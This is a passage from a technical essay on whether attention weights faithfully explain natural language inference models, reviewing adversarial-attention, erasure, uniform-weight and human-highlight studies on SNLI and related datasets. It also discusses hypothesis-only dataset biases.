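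A high correlation doesn't establish faithfulness either, because two measures can share a fault. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment on image classifiers in which many gradient-based methods produced similar-looking maps whether the network had learned from correct labels or random ones. Two such methods could agree closely without revealing anything about what the network had learned. In text, two measures might correlate only because both favour nouns and verbs.

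Both of Jain and Wallace's comparison measures also do not capture the direction of an effect, an objection that Liu and colleagues raised to the early tests of attention in general. Even with a tau of 1, a highlighted word could have made the model either more or less likely to predict contradiction.

A correlation is more informative when researchers have checked the comparison measure independently. Leave-one-out has an advantage here because it measures an actual change in the model's output, which the gradient only estimates. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends first calibrating such measures on data where the right answer is known. It tested attention on a dataset modified so that certain words were known to correlate with the label, and found that the weights on those words stood out only locally at best. This evidence against attention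 doesn't depend on gradients being right, but it comes from an artificial dataset.

As of 2026, researchers have not settled on how to measure word importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they define faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One definition requires the word scores to add up to the change in the model's output, which some methods guarantee by design. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features with the effect of changing those features directly. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not reliably correlate with its direction.

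Neely and colleagues suggested having people check whether explanations fit their intuitions about the task, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the attention weights and see whether the label changes, as Jain and Wallace did in the second half of their paper.

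## Does the label change when the attention weights are changed?

Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights of trained models and measured how much the output changed. They left everything before the attention step unchanged, so in the SNLI model the premise's hidden states stay the same and the classifier receives a different weighted average of them. They argued that if attention explains the label, moving it to other words should change the output. If the output does not change, the new weights are as plausible an explanation as the old ones.

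### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In their first experiment, they shuffled the weights at random. For the garden premise, a weight of 0.7 on "playing" might move to "the", while "playing" receives the tiny weight that "in" had before. They did this 100 times for each input, measured how far the label probabilities moved each time, and kept the median of the 100 distances. The distance measure was the same as in their leave-one-out test.

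Shuffling weights that are nearly equal barely changes them, so a small distance is informative only when the model had concentrated its attention. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median distance against the largest original weight. Many inputs combined a large weight with a tiny distance. In one negative film review, the heat map highlighted "waste" (from "what a waste of time"), yet the median change in output after shuffling was only 0.006. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling changed the output a lot, perhaps because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

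The second experiment was a deliberate search for what they called adversarial attention: weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the output almost unchanged. To measure the difference between two sets of weights, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σ_t α_t ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ Σ_t α′_t ln(α′_t / m_t), where m_t = (α_t + α′_t)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both. Changing the weights on three words from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gives a JSD of 0.31. The search looked for several alternative sets at once and favored those that differed from one another and from the original. It allowed the output to change by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. Jain and Wallace did not specify the limit for NLI.

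The search often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. It did only slightly worse when the original weights were concentrated on a few words, the case where a heat map looks most like an explanation.

The results for SNLI are harder to judge because Jain and Wallace gave no summary numbers for it in either experiment and put most of their plots on a website. The paper prints one adversarial example from SNLI. The hypothesis is "a man is running on foot", and the premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding up his bike. The search found different weights that changed the output by 0.002. But this premise has about 40 words, nearly three times the dataset's average, so the search had unusually many weights to adjust.

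Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody can say a model made a prediction *because* it attended to particular words if it would have made the same prediction while attending to others. They conceded that the adversarial weights might be very unlikely under the model's own attention component, and that one prediction might have several valid explanations. Their critics later pressed both points.

### How different weights can give the same output

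The classifier in Jain and Wallace's equations is linear before its final softmax or sigmoid, which makes the result easy to work out by hand. With classifier weights θ,

θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t)

So each word's hidden state has a score of its own, θ · h_t, and the model's output depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose there are just two labels and a positive score favours contradiction. Here are two sets of weights for three words of the garden premise, with invented scores:

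| Word | Score | Original weight | Contribution | New weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| playing | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| kid | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| garden | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | | 2.1 |

The output is identical although "playing" has gone from most of the attention to none. The JSD between the two sets is 0.42.

Such alternatives are easy to find because there are many more free weights than conditions on them. A premise of 14 words has 13 weights that can vary freely, since all 14 must sum to one. With three labels, the softmax output depends only on the two differences between the label scores, so holding it exactly constant imposes two conditions and leaves 11 directions in which the weights can move. A film review of 179 words with two labels leaves 177. How far the weights can move before one reaches zero depends on the scores,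 but softmax weights all start above zero, so they can always move at least a little. We therefore learn little about a particular model from the existence of an alternative, and more from how far the experiment's alternatives were from the original weights.

The table also separates two claims that a reader might draw from a heat map. The first, that "playing" supplied most of the score in this run, is true (1.6 of 2.1), no matter how many other sets of weights would also have given 2.1. The second, that the model would have answered differently if it had attended elsewhere, is false. Jain and Wallace's experiments test the second claim. The attention weights alone are not enough to establish even the first, because "kid" supplies 0.5 from a weight of 0.1, while "garden" supplies nothing from the same weight.

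### Erasing the most heavily weighted item

At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights at least rank the hidden states by their effect on the output. They set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the classifier on the new weighted average of the hidden states. They tested only text classification, using one dataset of questions sorted into ten topics (Yahoo Answers) and three of reviews sorted by rating.

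Their main model has two attention layers. The first combines the words of each sentence, and the second combines the sentences of the document. They tested the second layer, so the figures below are about sentences. For each document, they erased the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, another sentence chosen at random.

| Dataset | Only erasing the top sentence changed the label | Neither erasure changed the label |
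|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 87.7% |

In the few remaining documents, erasing the random sentence changed the label, whether or not erasing the top one did.

When erasing only one of the two sentences changed the label, it was usually the most attended sentence rather than the random one. Erasing the most attended sentence also nearly always changed the label probabilities more, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two sentences had nearly equal attention weights. These results mildly support attention as an explanation. But in at least 84% of documents, erasing the most attended sentence did not change the label, which Serrano and Smith found startling because the model often had ten sentences or fewer to attend to. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect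 was often close to zero.

They then erased items one after another until the label changed, and compared four orders: by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to the weight, by the product of the two, and at random. A good ranking should change the label after few erasures. Attention often beat the random order, but the gradient beat attention. In ten of the 16 models whose hidden states contained context, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did.

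Some models had a single layer of attention over all the words, typically hundreds of them. When these models had a recurrent encoder, the label often stayed the same until a large fraction of the words had been removed from the attention, far more than the handful that would stand out in a heat map. Without an encoder, each state belonged to a single word, and the label changed much sooner. Attention then did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states.

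Their classifier is linear too, so the toy example applies. Erasing an item with weight α_t and score s_t changes the total score s by

α_t / (1 − α_t) × (s − s_t)

Erasing "playing" raises the score by 0.8/0.2 × (2.1 − 2) = 0.4, from 2.1 to 2.5. The model becomes more confident of contradiction even though the erased word supplied three quarters of the evidence for it. Erasing "kid", which has an eighth of the weight, lowers the score to 1.8. The test measures how much an item differs from the average of everything else, and the label can change only if what remains favours another label. Erasing one sentence from a review where every sentence is enthusiastic therefore won't change the label.

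I would therefore not read the 84% to 90% as the share of documents in which the top sentence was idle.

 

Serrano and Smith themselves pointed out that a document can repeat its evidence, so any one of several sentences is enough to support the label. The gradient's advantage is harder to dismiss, because the gradient reflects what a hidden state contains.

An SNLI premise is one short sentence, and the label may depend on a single word, so there may be less repeated information to support the same label after erasure. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, repeated the erasure test on a wider range of tasks, including some with two texts. In question answering, the label changed quickly because the models attended to the answer itself and could not produce it once it was erased. In deciding whether two questions are paraphrases,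 which is much closer to NLI, the label changed late. They also trained a model on SNLI but did not discuss its erasure results separately.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results from the first half of Jain and Wallace's paper but raised two objections to the second half.

The first is that attention weights are not free parameters, because a component trained with the rest of the model computes them from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each input. They did not show that any model would produce such weights by itself, let alone consistently across a dataset.

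The second point is that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. Another set of weights with the same output does not make the original set false or meaningless. This argument works well if an explanation only has to be a plausible account of the decision, but less well if it has to be faithful to how the model made it. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not reveal how it gets from input to output. So they kept the idea of an adversary and set out to build a fairer one.

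*Attention is not not Explanation*, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, reports four tests on LSTM models, using Jain and Wallace's two-label text classification datasets. It leaves NLI to future work. This paper and Serrano and Smith's are the two most often discussed alongside *Attention is not Explanation*, and neither contains any NLI results.

Each model was trained again with equal weights on all words to test whether attention was necessary. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that were right.

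| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made almost no difference on the two news datasets, so scrambling it there predictably does little. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets, but kept SST as a borderline case.

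**Random seeds.** Training the same model from different random seeds also changes its attention weights, and a distance between two heat maps means little unless we know how large this ordinary variation is. Across eight models trained per dataset, the weights on SST hardly depended on the seed, which makes Jain and Wallace's distant adversarial alternatives look unusual. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between seeds that the adversarial distances were less remarkable.

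A guided classifier test imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a much simpler network that processes each word by itself. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
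| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights are clearly not arbitrary, because the simple network scored higher on all four datasets with them than with the weights it learned itself, though by less than 0.01 on SST.

**A trained adversary.** The last row of that table comes from the fourth test. Instead of searching for new weights input by input, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each input, it minimised

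TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where *a* is the adversary and *b* the original, TVD is the distance between their label probabilities, KL is a measure of how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

Training the adversaries partly worked. On IMDb, one adversary had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original, not far below the maximum, while its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average and its F1 was 0.905. On diabetes, at a similar distance (0.646), F1 fell considerably, to 0.690. For the same distance from the original weights, the trained adversaries generally matched the original predictions less closely than the input-by-input search did, and Wiegreffe and Pinter said the effect in Jain and Wallace's experiment was considerably exaggerated. They still agreed that their results should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true,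 faithful interpretation".

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main argument against the adversaries comes from their results with the guided classifier. On IMDb, the simple network had an F1 of 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. They took this as evidence that adversarial weights lack some information about the words that ordinary training captures.

That is fair but incomplete, because the adversary also trained its own LSTM. It could learn to carry the evidence from "terrible" into the hidden state at "was" and then attend to "was". A high weight on "was" would not help a network that sees each word alone, even though the adversary got its answer from that position. The test shows that ordinary attention tends to pick out words that are informative on their own, but not whether the weights reflect how a given model reached a given label. On IMDb, two models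 with almost the same predictions have very different heat maps.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tried to extend the trained adversary to NLI and question answering, but the training failed to produce attention that differed from the original. They reported this in one sentence, without numbers. This may be because attention is harder to manipulate when a model has two texts to relate, or because they did not find the right setting. The method can be sensitive to small changes in λ. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's results on SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the average JSD from 0.150 to 0.514.

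### The fall to 33.9% on SNLI

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) proposed that attention explains a model's output in tasks with two texts, such as NLI, but not in tasks with one, such as sentiment analysis. They tested two models on SNLI, one based on Jain and Wallace's design and the other on the single-row model of Rocktäschel and colleagues. They replaced the attention weights either throughout training and testing or in testing only.

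| Attention weights | SNLI, first model | SNLI, second model | IMDB, first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 75.7% | 78.1% | 90.7% |
| Uniform in training and testing | 33.9% | 33.9% | 89.9% |
| Random in training and testing | 34.1% | 33.8% | 90.1% |
| Uniform in testing only | 32.8% | 32.7% | 84.4% |
| Shuffled in testing only | 34.7% | 36.4% | 85.6% |

Making the attention weights equal lowered the first model's accuracy by 41.8 points on SNLI and 0.8 points on film reviews. On MNLI, accuracy fell by 26.6 points from 61.1%.

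Vashishth and colleagues explained the contrast with a short proof that attention over a single text is a kind of gate. A gated layer has the form

h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where X is the input, f transforms it and σ(g(X)) determines how much gets through. Let f leave the hidden states as they are, let g be the function that computes the attention scores, and replace σ with a softmax. The result is attention before the final summation. They argued that such weights are gates rather than attention and so do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. When the weights also depend on a second text Y, the reduction no longer holds, because g is no longer a function of X alone.

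The algebra is right, but it is closer to a change of name than to an argument about explanation. A gate's values could still show what the model used. An LSTM's gates also depend on two inputs, and they are still gates. Attention over the premise could also be written as f(X) ⊙ softmax(g(X, Y)), a gate on one sentence controlled by the other.

### How the hypothesis reaches the classifier

There is a simpler explanation for the fall on SNLI. In Vashishth and colleagues' equations, the classifier receives one vector:

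h_α = Σ_i α_i h_i

The h_i are the hidden states of the premise, and the hypothesis appears only in the formula for α_i. With uniform weights, the vector becomes the average of the premise states, so the model no longer uses the hypothesis.

No model can do NLI without the hypothesis. SNLI pairs every premise with one hypothesis of each kind, so the premise alone doesn't indicate the label. Always choosing entailment, the most common label in SNLI's test set, would score 34.3% (3,368 of 9,824 pairs). After training with uniform weights, both models scored 33.9%, no better than guessing.

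A film review reaches the classifier whatever the attention weights are, so changing them only blurs the input, whereas in the inference model the change removes half of the input. The drop of 41.8 points shows that attention was necessary in this model, but not that the size of each weight measures a word's importance.

In the original model by Rocktäschel and colleagues, the classifier also received the last hidden state of the hypothesis. Vashishth and colleagues don't mention this connection or include it in their equations, and their results make it very unlikely that their version had it. Because of cues such as "sleeping", a classifier with access to the hypothesis should have done much better than chance even with useless attention.

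The evidence is less direct for Jain and Wallace's SNLI model. In their equations, the classifier also receives only the weighted premise. Later papers that adopted the design, by Mohankumar and colleagues and by Kitada and Iyatomi (*Attention Meets Perturbations*, 2020), likewise describe a classifier that receives only the weighted states of one text. But an implementation can contain a connection that the equations omit, and none of these papers reports SNLI accuracy under uniform weights, which would settle the question.

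In this model, the hypothesis can affect the label only through the attention weights. The garden premise has the same seven hidden states whichever hypothesis it is paired with, so the classifier gets all its information about the hypothesis from the seven weights on those states. If two hypotheses produce the same weights, they must get the same label. In ESIM, three similar heat maps went with three different labels. That could happen here only if the small differences between the maps determined the label.

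For both the hypotheses "A kid is taking a nap" and "A kid is playing outside", a person would say that "playing" is the premise word that matters. This model cannot put all its attention on "playing" both times, because it would then have to give both pairs the same label. The weights have to signal the label as well as select words, and these two functions can conflict. A model might learn to attend to the full stop whenever the hypothesis contradicts the premise, if its LSTM had stored something there that the classifier treats as contradiction. Uniform weights would reduce that model to chance as well, even though its heat maps would highlight a full stop rather than a relevant word.

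Shuffling is a somewhat better test than uniform weights, since the shuffled weights still depend a little on the hypothesis. The first model's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 34.7%, so at least 41% of the test pairs must have changed from a right label to a wrong one. The corresponding minimum for film reviews is 5%. Vashishth and colleagues also repeated Jain and Wallace's measurement of the median change over 100 shuffles and found it much larger for tasks with two texts. So in NLI models built like this one, the label does change when the weights are shuffled. If Jain and Wallace's SNLI model was built as they described it, their general finding that shuffling makes little difference probably does not extend to it.

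This is compatible with their ice cream example. Nothing makes a random shuffle preserve the two differences between label scores, but a search can look for weights that do. It also fits the failure of the trained adversary, because a search only has to find new weights for one pair at a time, while an adversary needs a new way of signalling the hypothesis that works across the whole dataset. Such a scheme could exist, so the failure is suggestive at best.

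How much an NLI model relies on attention seems to depend more on its architecture than on the task. ESIM, whose later layers also receive both sentences directly, lost at most 1.5 points when Chen and colleagues retrained it without one direction of attention. The other direction remained, so this is not fully equivalent to the uniform-weight test, but 1.5 points is far less than 41.8.

A cleaner experiment would start from a model whose classifier also receives the hypothesis, as in the original design by Rocktäschel and colleagues. Uniform weights would then average the premise words but leave the hypothesis intact, and the drop in accuracy would measure what attention adds. To test the individual weights, one could shift a fixed amount of attention away from each premise word in turn and check whether the words with the largest weights had the largest effect on the label. None of these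 studies did this for NLI.

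## Do the highlighted words match those that people choose, and does a match matter?

Most people judge a heat map by whether it highlights the words they would have picked themselves. Two studies tested the attention of recurrent NLI models this way, comparing it with the human highlights in e-SNLI, and in both the match was poor. This is evidence against the plausibility of attention as an explanation. It would be evidence against its faithfulness only if the models reached their labels the way the annotators did, and on SNLI models can often reach the label in an easier way.

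### Attention against LIME and Anchors

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, used attention to select the words that form an explanation. Their model encodes both sentences with the same LSTM, computes a grid of alignment scores and labels about 81% of pairs correctly. The scores for the hypothesis words come from the grid's row for the last premise word, and those for the premise words come from the column for the last hypothesis word. A word belongs to the explanation if its score passes a cut-off.

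Thorne and colleagues compared this selection with LIME and Anchors, two methods that only need to run the model. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. Anchors searches for a set of words that keeps the label the same when other words are replaced. They ran both methods twice per pair, once on each sentence. They also trained a tagger directly on the human highlights.

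In the table, precision (P) is the percentage of a method's selected words that annotators had marked, recall (R) is the percentage of marked words that the method selected, and F1 combines the two. R1, R2 and R3 are extra training penalties, explained below.

| Method | Premise P | Premise R | Premise F1 | Hypothesis P | Hypothesis R | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
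| Attention | 20.0 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 46.7 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with R1 | 16.6 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 50.0 | 42.4 | 46.0 | – |
| Attention with R2 and R3 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 51.0 | – |
| Attention with R1, R2 and R3 | 19.2 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 63.0 | 57.8 | – |
| Anchors | 42.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 53.1 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 10 |
| LIME | 60.6 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 64 |
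| Tagger trained on highlights | 86.9 | 41.0 | 55.7 | 81.2 | 54.8 | 65.4 | 0.02 |
| Selecting every word | 18.5 | 100 | about 31 | 35.2 | 100 | about 52 | – |

Thorne and colleagues reported only the precision for selecting every word. The F1 scores in that row follow from it, because selecting every word finds all the marked ones. Plain attention had a lower F1 score than this method on both sentences, which is a worse result than the paper's discussion suggests. Its precision on the premise was 20.0%, barely above the 18.5% that random selection would average. On the hypothesis, attention picked marked words more often than chance but missed about two thirds of them.

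Some of this may be specific to the model. In the published equations, the classifier receives only the last hidden state of each sentence, multiplied by the attention weight on that last word. The weight on "playing" in the garden premise could therefore affect the label only by leaving less weight for "garden", and training would do little to shift weight toward informative words. The equations may simplify the code, but if they are accurate, we can infer little about ESIM from the low scores, because every weight in ESIM feeds into a comparison.

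### Pushing attention towards fewer words

Thorne and colleagues tried to improve the match without training on the highlights. They borrowed from multiple instance learning, in which a model sees labels only for groups of items and has to work out which items are responsible. Here the groups are sentences and the items are words. They added three penalties to the training loss, where a^p and a^h are the normalised attention weights over the premise and the hypothesis:

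R1 = H(a^p) + H(a^h)

R2 = (max a^p − 1[label is not neutral])² + (max a^h − 1)²

R3 = (min a^p)² + (min a^h)²

H is the entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal, so R1 discourages evenly spread attention. R2 encourages at least one heavily weighted word in each sentence, except in the premise of a neutral pair, where e-SNLI has no highlights. R3 encourages at least one word with almost no weight.

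With all three penalties, F1 on the hypothesis rose from 39.9 to 57.8, close to Anchors and about six points above selecting every word. Most of the gain was in recall. Judging by precision and recall, the penalised model selected roughly 1.2 words for each word that the annotators marked, up from 0.75. That seems odd for penalties meant to concentrate attention. It may be because the penalties act on the normalised weights, while the cut-off, as the paper defines it, applies to the raw scores. The annotators' highlights also influenced the result, because Thorne and colleagues used the validation set to choose models with a high F1 on the hypothesis.

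On the premise, F1 rose only from 19.6 to 22.2. Thorne and colleagues suspected that this was because their LSTM encodes the two sentences separately, when the reason for a label usually lies in a pair of words. The penalties may also have limited the gain. For a neutral sentence pair, R2 pushes the largest premise weight toward zero. But the weights sum to one, so in a seven-word premise the largest can't fall below 1/7, and R2 is lowest when all seven are equal, which is the pattern R1 penalizes most.

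### What the better methods add

LIME explained the same model that produced the attention weights. LIME removes words and measures how the output changes, so its F1 of 53.7 on the premise suggests that the model's output responded to many of the premise words that people marked. The attention weights didn't pick out those words, which is indirect evidence that the attention map was unfaithful as well as implausible. The evidence isn't conclusive, because annotators mark mostly nouns and verbs, and removing any noun or verb probably changes the output more than removing "the".

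LIME is much slower, though. At 64 seconds per pair on one processor thread, it would need about a week for SNLI's test set, whereas attention would need under two minutes.

The tagger had the highest F1 on both sentences, but its results show that a good match can have little to do with explaining a decision. Thorne and colleagues noticed that it tended to highlight words that annotators often choose, such as "man", "woman", "dog" and "people", rather than the words that determined the label for a particular pair. In a sample of 250 pairs, they found that the hypothesis repeated all or part of the premise's subject 60% of the time, so these words are often irrelevant to the label.

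### A similarity rule that matches people better

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders in Natural Language Inference* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2021) uses a more conventional design. A bidirectional LSTM encodes both sentences. Attention compares each word's hidden state with the final state of the other sentence, which gives one row of weights per sentence. The classifier receives the weighted averages together with the final states, so information about both sentences can reach it without passing through attention.

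They tested the model on the entailment pairs in the e-SNLI test set, about 3,000 of them, and compared its attention with a rule that involves no trained NLI model at all. The rule scores a word *w* by its total similarity to the words *v* of the other sentence:

score(w) = Σ_v cos(w, v)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings. The rule leaves out stop words and rescales each sentence's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the garden entailment pair, "playing" would get a high score if its embedding is close to those of "fun", "kid" and "garden".

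Nguyen and colleagues found that the rule matched the human highlights fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 over the whole test set, although the match varied a lot from pair to pair. Attention matched much less well. Their published numbers for attention come from an indirect comparison, with the rule as the reference. They counted a word as important if the rule scored it above a cut-off, then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well the human highlights and the attention weights picked out the important words. The AUC is the chance that an important word ranks above an unimportant one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

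| Cut-off for the rule | AUC of human highlights | AUC of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The human highlights agreed with the rule better than attention did at 85% of the cut-offs tried. Attention was barely better than guessing at most cut-offs. Much of the attention weight was on determiners, punctuation and other stop words.

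The rule had an advantage, however, because it never selects a stop word, and nouns, verbs and adjectives make up 73% of the words that annotators highlighted in the test set. It would have been fairer to compare the rule with attention after removing the stop words. A French conference paper from 2022, *Filtering and regularization to improve the plausibility of attention weights in NLI*, reports that masks based on parts of speech, or a penalty that makes the weights sparse, make attention considerably more plausible. But blanking out the stop words in a finished heat map would not change the model's computation, so the map would look better to people without describing the model more accurately.

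### What the highlights reward

The scores also depend on the instructions that Camburu and colleagues gave their annotators, who were told to skip words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise and to mark nothing in the premise of a neutral pair. A model has no such instructions. To infer "A kid is having fun in the garden" from "A kid is playing in the garden", it has to establish that the kid and the garden are the same in both sentences. A faithful map could well highlight "kid" and "garden", and both would count as errors.

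Neutral premises are a bigger problem, because they make up about a third of the data and every word selected in one is wrong by definition. Thorne and colleagues do not mention excluding these pairs, so their premise scores probably include them, which would lower the precision of any method that always selects at least one word.

The instructions also differed by label in how complete an explanation had to be. Camburu and colleagues asked annotators to justify every part of an entailed hypothesis that was missing from the premise, but accepted a single reason for neutral and contradictory pairs. If a hypothesis contradicts its premise in both the colour of a coat and the number of people, an annotator could mark only the colour. A model that relied on the number would then score zero, even if its map faithfully showed which words it used. Thorne and colleagues reduced this problem by counting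 a word as marked if any annotator had marked it.

People agree fairly well about which words to highlight. In *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) found that individual e-SNLI annotators matched the majority choice of the three annotators with an average F1 of 0.80. This slightly overstates agreement, because each annotator is part of the majority. Still, random highlighting can't explain the low scores for attention.

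### Matching people and accounting for the output

*ERASER* measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness. It scores agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when human-marked words rank near the top. One of its faithfulness measures is comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted label's probability after removing several different amounts of the top-ranked words. DeYoung and colleagues tested a transformer with an LSTM and a single row of attention on top.

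| Ranking method | e-SNLI: agreement with people | e-SNLI: fall in probability | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.259 | 0.058 |

On e-SNLI, the two measures ranked the methods in the same order, with LIME far ahead and attention only a little better than random. On film reviews, they ranked the three methods in opposite orders. Attention agreed best with people, but removing its top words had the smallest effect. Choosing a method by its agreement with people would therefore have worked well for NLI but badly for reviews.

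LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by removing words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also tested the model on only the top-ranked words. On e-SNLI, the probability of the label fell by 0.583 when only attention's top words were left and by 0.487 when only random words were left, so attention's top words preserved the model's answer less well than random ones.

Closer agreement with people's choices doesn't necessarily make attention better at identifying the words that influence a model. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) trained attention on human marks. People preferred its maps in 35% of comparisons and those of ordinary attention in 18%, but searching by the trained weights took longer to find the most influential word than searching at random. Basu and Chakraborty's near-zero correlations in language models, mentioned at the start,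 suggest that matching human choices and identifying influential words remain separate properties in newer systems.

### Right labels without the premise

One reason to expect the highlighted words to differ from those people choose is that a model can often predict an NLI label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label for 67.0% of the test pairs, almost twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a BiLSTM and got 69.0%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), the two models got between 52% and 56%.

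The classifiers could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses used the same few tricks. To contradict a caption about people doing something, a worker could write that they were asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted how often hypotheses containing a given word had a given label:

| Word in the hypothesis | Label | Share with that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
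| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| cat | contradiction | 84% | 49 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| because | neutral | 83% | 23 |
| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |

"Cat" is probably on the list because many of the photographs show dogs. General words such as "instrument" and "animal" are associated with entailment because replacing "guitar" or "dog" with a broader term is an easy way to write a hypothesis that must be true. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the example in the workers' instructions, in which two dogs run through a field. Its entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and its neutral one added that the dogs were running to catch a stick.

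Newer data have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers also predict labels well without seeing the premises when language models write the hypotheses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues for contradiction in SNLI, and trains a model to rely less on such cues.

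Such cues also distort the scores. If a model uses only "nap" to label the napping pair, a faithful map highlights only that word. Annotators would most likely mark both "playing" and "nap". The faithful map would therefore score perfectly on the hypothesis but zero on the premise, while a misleading map that also highlighted "playing" would score perfectly on both.

A good match on the hypothesis is therefore also weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. "Nap" is both the cue and the word that a person would give as the reason, so a map that highlights it would look right whether or not the model had used the premise. A highlighted premise word is more informative, provided the highlighting method is reliable.

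Camburu and colleagues showed that a model can predict the right label without having a good reason for it, because the cues that identify a label are mostly no use for justifying it. They trained one model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the first model got 66 labels right, but the second model's explanations earned fewer than seven points out of 100.

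It is harder to establish how much the attention models relied on cues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. ESIM labelled 92.6% of the easy pairs correctly and 71.3% of the hard ones. The gap fits their conclusion that such models rely heavily on cues, but easy pairs may also be easier for other reasons, and 71.3% is far too high for a model that ignores the premise. ESIM probably uses both the cues and the premise, in proportions that vary from pair to pair and that nobody can tell from the label.

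Nguyen and colleagues welcomed the bias in SNLI because, they argued, if attention reflected the model's reasoning on biased data, its maps should look implausible to anyone unaware of the bias. By that argument, the poor scores they reported for attention would be compatible with faithful maps. But attention favoured determiners and punctuation, which are not known cues to the bias, so the bias is an unconvincing explanation for those maps.

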